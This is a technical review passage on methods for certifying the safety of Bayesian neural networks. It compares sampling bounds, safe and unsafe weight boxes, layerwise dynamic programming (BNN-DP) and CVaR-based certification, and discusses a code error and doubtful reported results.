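An estimate from sampled networks can differ from P_safe by more than θ, with probability up to γ. Wicker and colleagues argued in 2020 that a statistical bound like this can't give the certified guarantees that safety-critical systems need. Their method computes a lower bound on P_safe that holds with certainty.

However, the user chooses γ before sampling, which is why Cardelli and colleagues call their guarantees a priori. Making γ tiny takes fairly few extra samples. For θ = 0.075, the Okamoto bound requires 292 networks at γ = 0.075, 1,290 at one in a million and 1,904 at one in a billion. At such levels, a software bug is a more realistic danger than an unlucky draw. A bound that holds with certainty also depends on q just as much as an estimate does.

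### Safe boxes of weights

If a region of weight space lies entirely inside H, the set of safe weights, its probability under q is a lower bound on P_safe. Wicker and colleagues use boxes as these regions:

1. Draw a weight vector from q.
2. Put a box around it by letting each weight vary by up to r standard deviations in either direction.
3. Compute bounds on the output that hold for all weights in the box and all inputs in T.
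4. Keep the box if these bounds lie inside S, and discard it otherwise.
5. Repeat this N times, make sure that no part of weight space counts twice, and add up the probabilities of the boxes.

Interval bound propagation needs only a small change to compute the bounds in step 3. Both the weight and the unit's value now vary, so the lowest and highest values of their product are among the four products of their end points. For a weight between −0.2 and 0.3 and a unit between 1 and 2, the four products are −0.2, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.6, so the range is [−0.4, 0.6]. Adding up such ranges gives the range of the next unit's input. One pass through the layers bounds the outputs of every network in the box.

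Linear bounds are tighter but take more work, because a product of two varying quantities is not linear even without a ReLU. If w is at least w_L and z is at least z_L, then (w − w_L)(z − z_L) can't be negative. Multiplying this out gives

w · z ≥ w_L · z + z_L · w − w_L · z_L,

which is linear in w and z. A similar inequality bounds the product from above.

The probability in step 5 has a simple formula if the weights are independent Gaussians with means μ_j and standard deviations σ_j. For a box with sides from l_j to u_j, it is

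P(box) = ∏_j [ Φ((u_j − μ_j)/σ_j) − Φ((l_j − μ_j)/σ_j) ],

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For other kinds of q, the 2020 paper suggests estimating this probability by sampling. That largely defeats the purpose, because the result then has a statistical error again.

In the two-weight example, f^w(x) = w2 · ReLU(w1 · x), T is [0.9, 1.1] and outputs up to 1 are safe. Suppose the draw is (0.8, 0.5) and each weight may vary by 0.3. Then w1 · x lies between 0.45 and 1.21. Multiplying by w2, which lies between 0.2 and 0.8, gives outputs between 0.09 and 0.968, so every network in the box is safe. The box holds 3.6% of the probability. Someone who knows the shape of H can do much better with three boxes:

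| w1 | w2 | Largest output on T | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to 0 | −4 to 4 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0 to 4 | −4 to 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 0 to 0.95 | 0 to 0.95 | 0.993 | 0.108 |

The boxes touch only at their edges, so their probabilities can be added, which shows that P_safe is at least 0.858. The true value is 0.941. Nearly all of the missing probability lies beyond the third box, where one weight is large and the other is small. Smaller boxes could recover part of this probability.

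### Reported bounds and an error in the code

Wicker and colleagues tested the method on a BNN with 512 hidden units that advises pilots how to avoid a collision. It has four inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft, and chooses among nine pieces of advice. Of the four properties tested, two require a particular piece of advice to have the highest score throughout a region, and two require that it never has the highest score there. The table gives the lower bounds on P_safe, each based on 2,000 to 10,500 boxes.

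| Property | Interval bounds | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Descend" always highest | 0.9739 (136 s) | 0.9798 (723 s) |
| "Climb" always highest | 0.9701 (117 s) | 0.9867 (628 s) |
| "Descend" never highest | 0.9999 (26 s) | 0.9999 (139 s) |
| "Climb" never highest | 0.9999 (26 s) | 0.9999 (148 s) |

They also reported high bounds for classifiers of handwritten digits. For a network with two hidden layers of 512 units, the average bound was within 5% of an estimate from 500 sampled networks.

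Batten and colleagues later found an error in the published code. For each weight separately, the code combines the ranges from all the boxes, and then it multiplies the probabilities of these combined ranges. It should compute the probability of each box and add up the results. For example, if one box in a plane covers 0 to 1 in both directions and another covers 1 to 2, the code combines the ranges to 0 to 2 in each direction and counts the whole large square, although half of it lies in neither box. With thousands of weights, the region it counts can be vastly larger than the boxes. Batten and colleagues asked two experts to review this part of the code without telling them that it might contain an error, and both found the same error.

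With the error corrected, the average bound is only 0.22 for the network with two layers of 512 units and 0 for the one with two layers of 1,024 units. Batten and colleagues did not recompute the collision avoidance results, which may also be too high. The method itself is correct, but the theorem's guarantee does not rule out errors in the program that computes the bounds.

### Why the bound weakens with size

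A box extending three standard deviations on either side of the mean contains 99.73% of the probability for one weight. If the weights are independent, these probabilities multiply, so for 1,000 weights the box contains 0.9973^1000, or about 0.067, of the probability. No other box of the same size can contain more, because this one is centred on the mean. A box of the same size centred on a random draw typically contains about 10^−16 of the probability for 1,000 weights.

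| Number of weights | Probability of a box of ±3 standard deviations | Half-width needed for a probability of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.995 | 2.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.067 | 4.05 |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10^−12 | 4.56 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−1174 | 5.45 |

Using more boxes of the same size doesn't solve the problem, since the number required grows exponentially with the number of weights. Wider boxes seem more promising, since a half-width of 5.45 standard deviations would be enough even for a million weights (last column of the table).

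It is hard to prove that such a wide box is safe. Suppose a unit adds up 784 inputs of equal size, each multiplied by its own random weight. The standard deviation of the sum is only √784 = 28 times that of a single term, because most of the random deviations cancel. But the box also contains the network in which all 784 weights deviate by five standard deviations in the same harmful direction, which puts the sum 5 · 28 = 140 standard deviations from its mean. Such a network would practically never occur in a sample, but the box can't be counted if even one network in it is unsafe.

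The method therefore works best if the standard deviations are tiny. In the six networks that Wicker and colleagues used to classify digits, they were about 0.00001. Pixel values are at most 1, so shifting all 784 of a unit's weights by five standard deviations changes its input by at most 784 · 5 · 0.00001 ≈ 0.04. With standard deviations of 0.001, the change could be as large as 3.9, which is enough to switch many ReLUs on or off. But a BNN with such small standard deviations as 0.00001 is hardly different from an ordinary network. Its draws are nearly the same, so verifying the mean network would already give a good idea of the result.

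### Growing the boxes

In the 2020 method, every box has the same size in standard deviations, and the user has to find a good size by trial and error. Batten and colleagues instead start with a small box around each draw, enlarge it in equal steps until the check fails, and keep the largest box that passed.

In the two-weight example, if the box around the draw (0.8, 0.5) grows in steps of 0.1, it passes at half-widths 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. At 0.4 the output can reach 1.19, so the box fails and the growth stops. The box of half-width 0.3 contains nine times as much probability as the box of half-width 0.1. With a thousand weights, tripling every side can multiply the probability by up to 3^1000.

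Their second algorithm also uses the gradient of the score difference between the correct class and its rival to find which way each weight can move safely. For each weight, the box extends further in the direction that raises the difference, or in both directions if the gradient is zero. The gradient is zero for weights that lead into a ReLU that is off, like w1 in the draw (−0.7, 2.3). Computing the gradients adds at most 3.3% to the running time.

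The table shows average lower bounds on P_safe, in percent. Each method used the same number of bound computations per image. ε is the largest change allowed in each pixel.

| Network | ε | Fixed boxes | Growing boxes | Growing boxes with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 layer of 128 | 0.025 | 26.0 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| Digits, 1 layer of 512 | 0.025 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
| Digits, 2 layers of 50 | 0.01 | 58.6 | 67.3 | 71.8 |
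| Digits, 2 layers of 256 | 0.001 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| Digits, 2 layers of 512 | 0.001 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 26.1 |
| Digits, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 35.6 |

According to the paper's abstract, the bounds are up to 40% tighter, but the largest gain in these results is 32.4 percentage points. The gains are greatest for networks with one hidden layer. In the photograph classifier, only the last three layers have random weights. Here ε is 0, so T contains only the image itself, and ordinary predictions from sampled networks would be enough to estimate P_safe.

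The results differ greatly between images, which the averages do not show. For one photograph, the bound rose from 36.5% to 97.8% when the boxes used the gradient. For a digit classifier with one layer of 256 units, 89.1% of the correctly classified images had bounds above 99.9% or below 0.1%, so a better search could barely change the bound for most of them.

Batten and colleagues prove that growing a box never gives a worse bound than the fixed box it starts from. They claim the same for the version with gradients, but its first box is already larger than the fixed one and may contain an unsafe network that the fixed box excludes. The claim therefore holds only if the extra stretch is small enough.

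### Samples and boxes compared

Batten and colleagues also drew 50 networks from each BNN and checked each one with interval bounds. For most BNNs, the share that passed was higher than any of the bounds from boxes. But the sample is so small that even if all 50 networks pass, the lower end of the two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is only 0.929.

Interval bounds are sound, so this lower limit is valid for P_safe. With a one-sided limit and a failure probability of one in a million, 50 passes out of 50 give a lower limit of 0.759, and 500 out of 500 give 0.973. For most of the networks in the table, these quick checks are a much better use of computing time than searching for boxes.

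Boxes have an advantage over sampling for showing that P_safe is extremely close to 1. Suppose a BNN has 1,000 weights and the check succeeds for the box containing all weights within six standard deviations of the mean. This one check proves that P_safe is at least 0.999998. Sampling would take about 1.5 million passes in a row to support the same bound at 95% confidence. So it makes sense to try one large box around the mean before sampling, at least for a small network with a narrow q.

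### Upper bounds and averaged decisions

A low bound from safe boxes may mean that the BNN is fragile or just that the search for boxes went badly. In 2023, Wicker and colleagues added an upper bound, which helps to tell these cases apart. For each sampled network, they run an attack to find an input in T where the network fails. They then put a box around the network's weights and compute the outputs at that input for the whole box. If all these outputs lie outside S, every network in the box is unsafe. One minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes is an upper bound on P_safe.

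In the two-weight example, the attack would find x = 1.1. If w1 is between 1.5 and 4 and w2 is between 1 and 4, the output at this input is at least 1.65, so this whole box of weights is unsafe. The box contains 1.1% of the probability. Together with the three safe boxes, this proves that P_safe lies between 0.858 and 0.989.

Boxes can also bound the averaged prediction, and therefore decision robustness. The boxes don't have to be safe for this. For each box, the method computes the lowest probability that any network in it assigns to the correct class anywhere in T. It then averages these values, weighted by the boxes' probabilities, and counts everything outside the boxes as zero. If the boxes contain 90% of q's probability and every network in them assigns the correct class at least 0.8 throughout T, the average is at least 0.72. For an upper bound, the method uses the highest probabilities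 instead and counts everything outside the boxes as one.

If boxes overlap, adding their probabilities counts the overlaps more than once. Wicker and colleagues therefore use Bonferroni's inequality, by which the probability of a union is at least the sum of the individual probabilities minus the sum of the probabilities of all pairwise overlaps. The overlap of two boxes is also a box, so its probability is easy to compute.

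They applied the method to a collision avoidance system of 40 BNNs, whose input space they divided into 1.8 million regions. They reported a P_safe above 0.98 for 74% of the regions and below 0.05 for about 21%. The computation took 61 hours.

However, these figures can't come from the settings the paper describes. The paper uses five boxes per region, each with a half-width of 2.5 standard deviations, in networks with 125 hidden units and more than a thousand weights. By the volume calculation, the five boxes together contain less than a hundred-thousandth of the probability, which is too little to prove a P_safe of 0.98.

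The traffic sign result, in which the average probability of "speed limit" stays at 0.81 or more, has the same problem. The paper describes three boxes with a half-width of three standard deviations in a network with 471,000 parameters. If all the parameters are random, the boxes contain less than 10^−550 of the probability, and the formula gives a lower bound of practically zero. The boxes may have been wider than the paper states, or the code may still have contained the error from 2020. Until someone recomputes the result, it is weak evidence that the method works on networks of this size.

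The method also depended on training the traffic sign network for robustness, which reduced its accuracy from 98% to 72%. Without such training, Wicker and colleagues could not certify any images.

A stored list of networks from HMC avoids the volume problem. Each box shrinks to a single network, whose probability is known exactly, so the bounds on the average prediction are averages of the bounds for the individual networks. For the collision avoidance system trained with HMC, the lower and upper bounds were 0.11 apart on average and up to 0.72 apart. Computing them took 0.07 seconds per region.

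### Averaging one layer at a time

Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023), in *BNN-DP*, avoid boxes in weight space altogether. They bound the average prediction over all weights, for every input in T, by working backwards through the network. Let V_K(z) be the average final output if the last hidden layer has the values z. Only the last layer's weights are still random at this point. The function for the layer before follows from it,

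V_{k−1}(z) = E[ V_k(ReLU(W_{k−1} z)) ],

where the average runs over the weights W_{k−1} of one layer only (leaving out constant terms). After the first layer, V_0(x) is the average output for input x. This step-by-step approach, known as dynamic programming, requires the weights of different layers to be independent, which they are in the usual variational approximations.

For a given z, a sum of Gaussian weights times fixed numbers is Gaussian, with a known mean and variance. The method can therefore average over the random deviations, which cancel, whereas a box must cover their worst combination. Suppose w2 in the two-weight example had mean 1 instead of 0. Then V_1(z) is z, and V_0(x) is the average of ReLU(w1 · x), which is 0.399x for positive x. The average output on T therefore lies between 0.359 and 0.439, so the decision is robust, although some sampled networks have outputs above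 1.

In deeper networks, the functions V_k are curved and have no simple formula. Adams and colleagues bound them above and below by piecewise linear functions. Gaussian weights can take any value, so the bounds have to hold for arbitrarily large z, which would make a single linear piece too loose.

The method can't compute P_safe because it averages over the weights at one input at a time. Even replacing the final output with 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe would give the smallest probability of safety at any single input, which is only an upper bound on P_safe.

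On images of clothing, Adams and colleagues obtained certified lower bounds that were 93% higher on average than those from an earlier method by Berrada and colleagues (2021), and computed them about a thousand times as fast. The earlier method uses Lagrange multipliers, a standard tool for optimisation under constraints, but its multipliers are functions rather than numbers. The best possible functions would give an exact result, but finding them is impractical, so the method uses simpler ones. It also requires weights with a bounded range, so the tails of a Gaussian q have to be cut off.

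Sources differ on which quantity Berrada and colleagues bound. Batten and colleagues call it P_safe, while Wicker and colleagues (2023) call it a special case of decision robustness. The second description fits the comparison by Adams and colleagues, which is about average predictions.

### The worst share of the outcomes

Both P_safe and the average prediction can hide how severe a BNN's failures are. *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. CVaR is the average over the worst outcomes, which make up a chosen share α of all outcomes, so α = 1 gives the ordinary average.

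As the outcome they use the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the correct class. It ranges from −1 for a confident correct prediction to 1 for a confident mistake. Suppose ten predictions from each of two BNNs give these values:

| | Eight correct predictions | Two mistakes | Share correct | CVaR for α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNN A | all −0.8 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 80% | 0.1 |
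| BNN B | all −0.8 | 0.1 and 0.7 | 80% | 0.4 |

Counting correct predictions makes the two BNNs look equal, but one of B's mistakes is far more confident.

Their tool, RAC-BNN, estimates the CVaR by drawing random inputs and random weights. It also computes a region that contains nearly all of the outputs. The sides of this region have given directions, and it is the smallest such region that includes all the sampled outputs. For ten classes and 20 sides, 5,839 samples are enough to ensure, with 99.9% confidence, that at most 1% of the output distribution lies outside the region. This is quick because each sample is one ordinary prediction. Zhang and colleagues report that the tool gives tighter bounds than an existing method on complex tasks and takes less computing time.

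Like other measures based on random inputs, this CVaR is too optimistic if an attacker chooses the input. A worst-case CVaR would have to use each sampled network's smallest margin over T. A verifier that returns lower bounds on the margin could provide this, so CVaR can be combined with verification.

The confidence bound for the CVaR is also weak when there are many classes. It contains a term proportional to N^(−1/n), where N is the number of samples and n the number of outputs. With ten classes, a million samples reduce N^(−1/n) only to 0.25, which is then multiplied by a constant of about 155. The bound therefore allows an error of more than 38, although the CVaR always lies between −1 and 1. Each prediction's outcome is a single number, so it would be better to apply a one-dimensional bound directly to the outcomes.

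### How the methods compare

Instead of measuring P_safe, one can change the BNN so that P_safe is 1. According to Wicker and colleagues (2023), Lechner and colleagues did this for controllers in 2021 by looking for safe sets of weights and removing all other weights from the posterior. Batten and colleagues note that this approach only works for small networks.

More recently, searching for safe and unsafe regions has been useful for random inputs. Li and colleagues study fixed networks and repeatedly subdivide the input space, concentrating on the boundary between safe and unsafe regions. Wicker and colleagues considered a similar subdivision for weights, of which even a small BNN has thousands, but expected it to increase computing time sharply.

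The table compares the methods. "Certain" means that the bound has no probability of error if the software is correct.

| Method | Quantity bounded | Guarantee | Posteriors allowed | Largest network or test | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting verified samples (Cardelli and colleagues) | P_safe, from both sides | Within θ, with probability at least 1 − γ | Any that supply independent draws | 512 hidden units with a verifier; 4.3 million weights with attacks | One verifier run per sampled network |
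| Fixed boxes (Wicker and colleagues, 2020) | P_safe, from below | Certain | Independent Gaussians | Two layers of 512 units (corrected bound 0.22) | 26 to 723 s per property |
| Growing boxes (Batten and colleagues) | P_safe, from below | Certain | Any for which one can compute the probability of a box | Two layers of 512 units (bound 0.26) | Up to 3.3% more than fixed boxes |
| Safe and unsafe boxes (Wicker and colleagues, 2023) | P_safe and average prediction, from both sides | Certain | Gaussians, stored lists | 471,000 parameters (result doubtful) | 0.07 to 34 s per input |
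| BNN-DP (Adams and colleagues) | Average prediction, from both sides | Certain | Gaussians; in principle also HMC and dropout | Classifiers for CIFAR-10 | About a thousandth of the time of Berrada and colleagues |
| Functional multipliers (Berrada and colleagues) | Average prediction | Certain | Bounded range only | Classifiers for images of clothing | About a thousand times that of BNN-DP |
| RAC-BNN (Zhang and colleagues) | CVaR over random inputs and weights | Holds with a chosen confidence | Any that supply independent draws | Classifier for digits | One prediction per sample |
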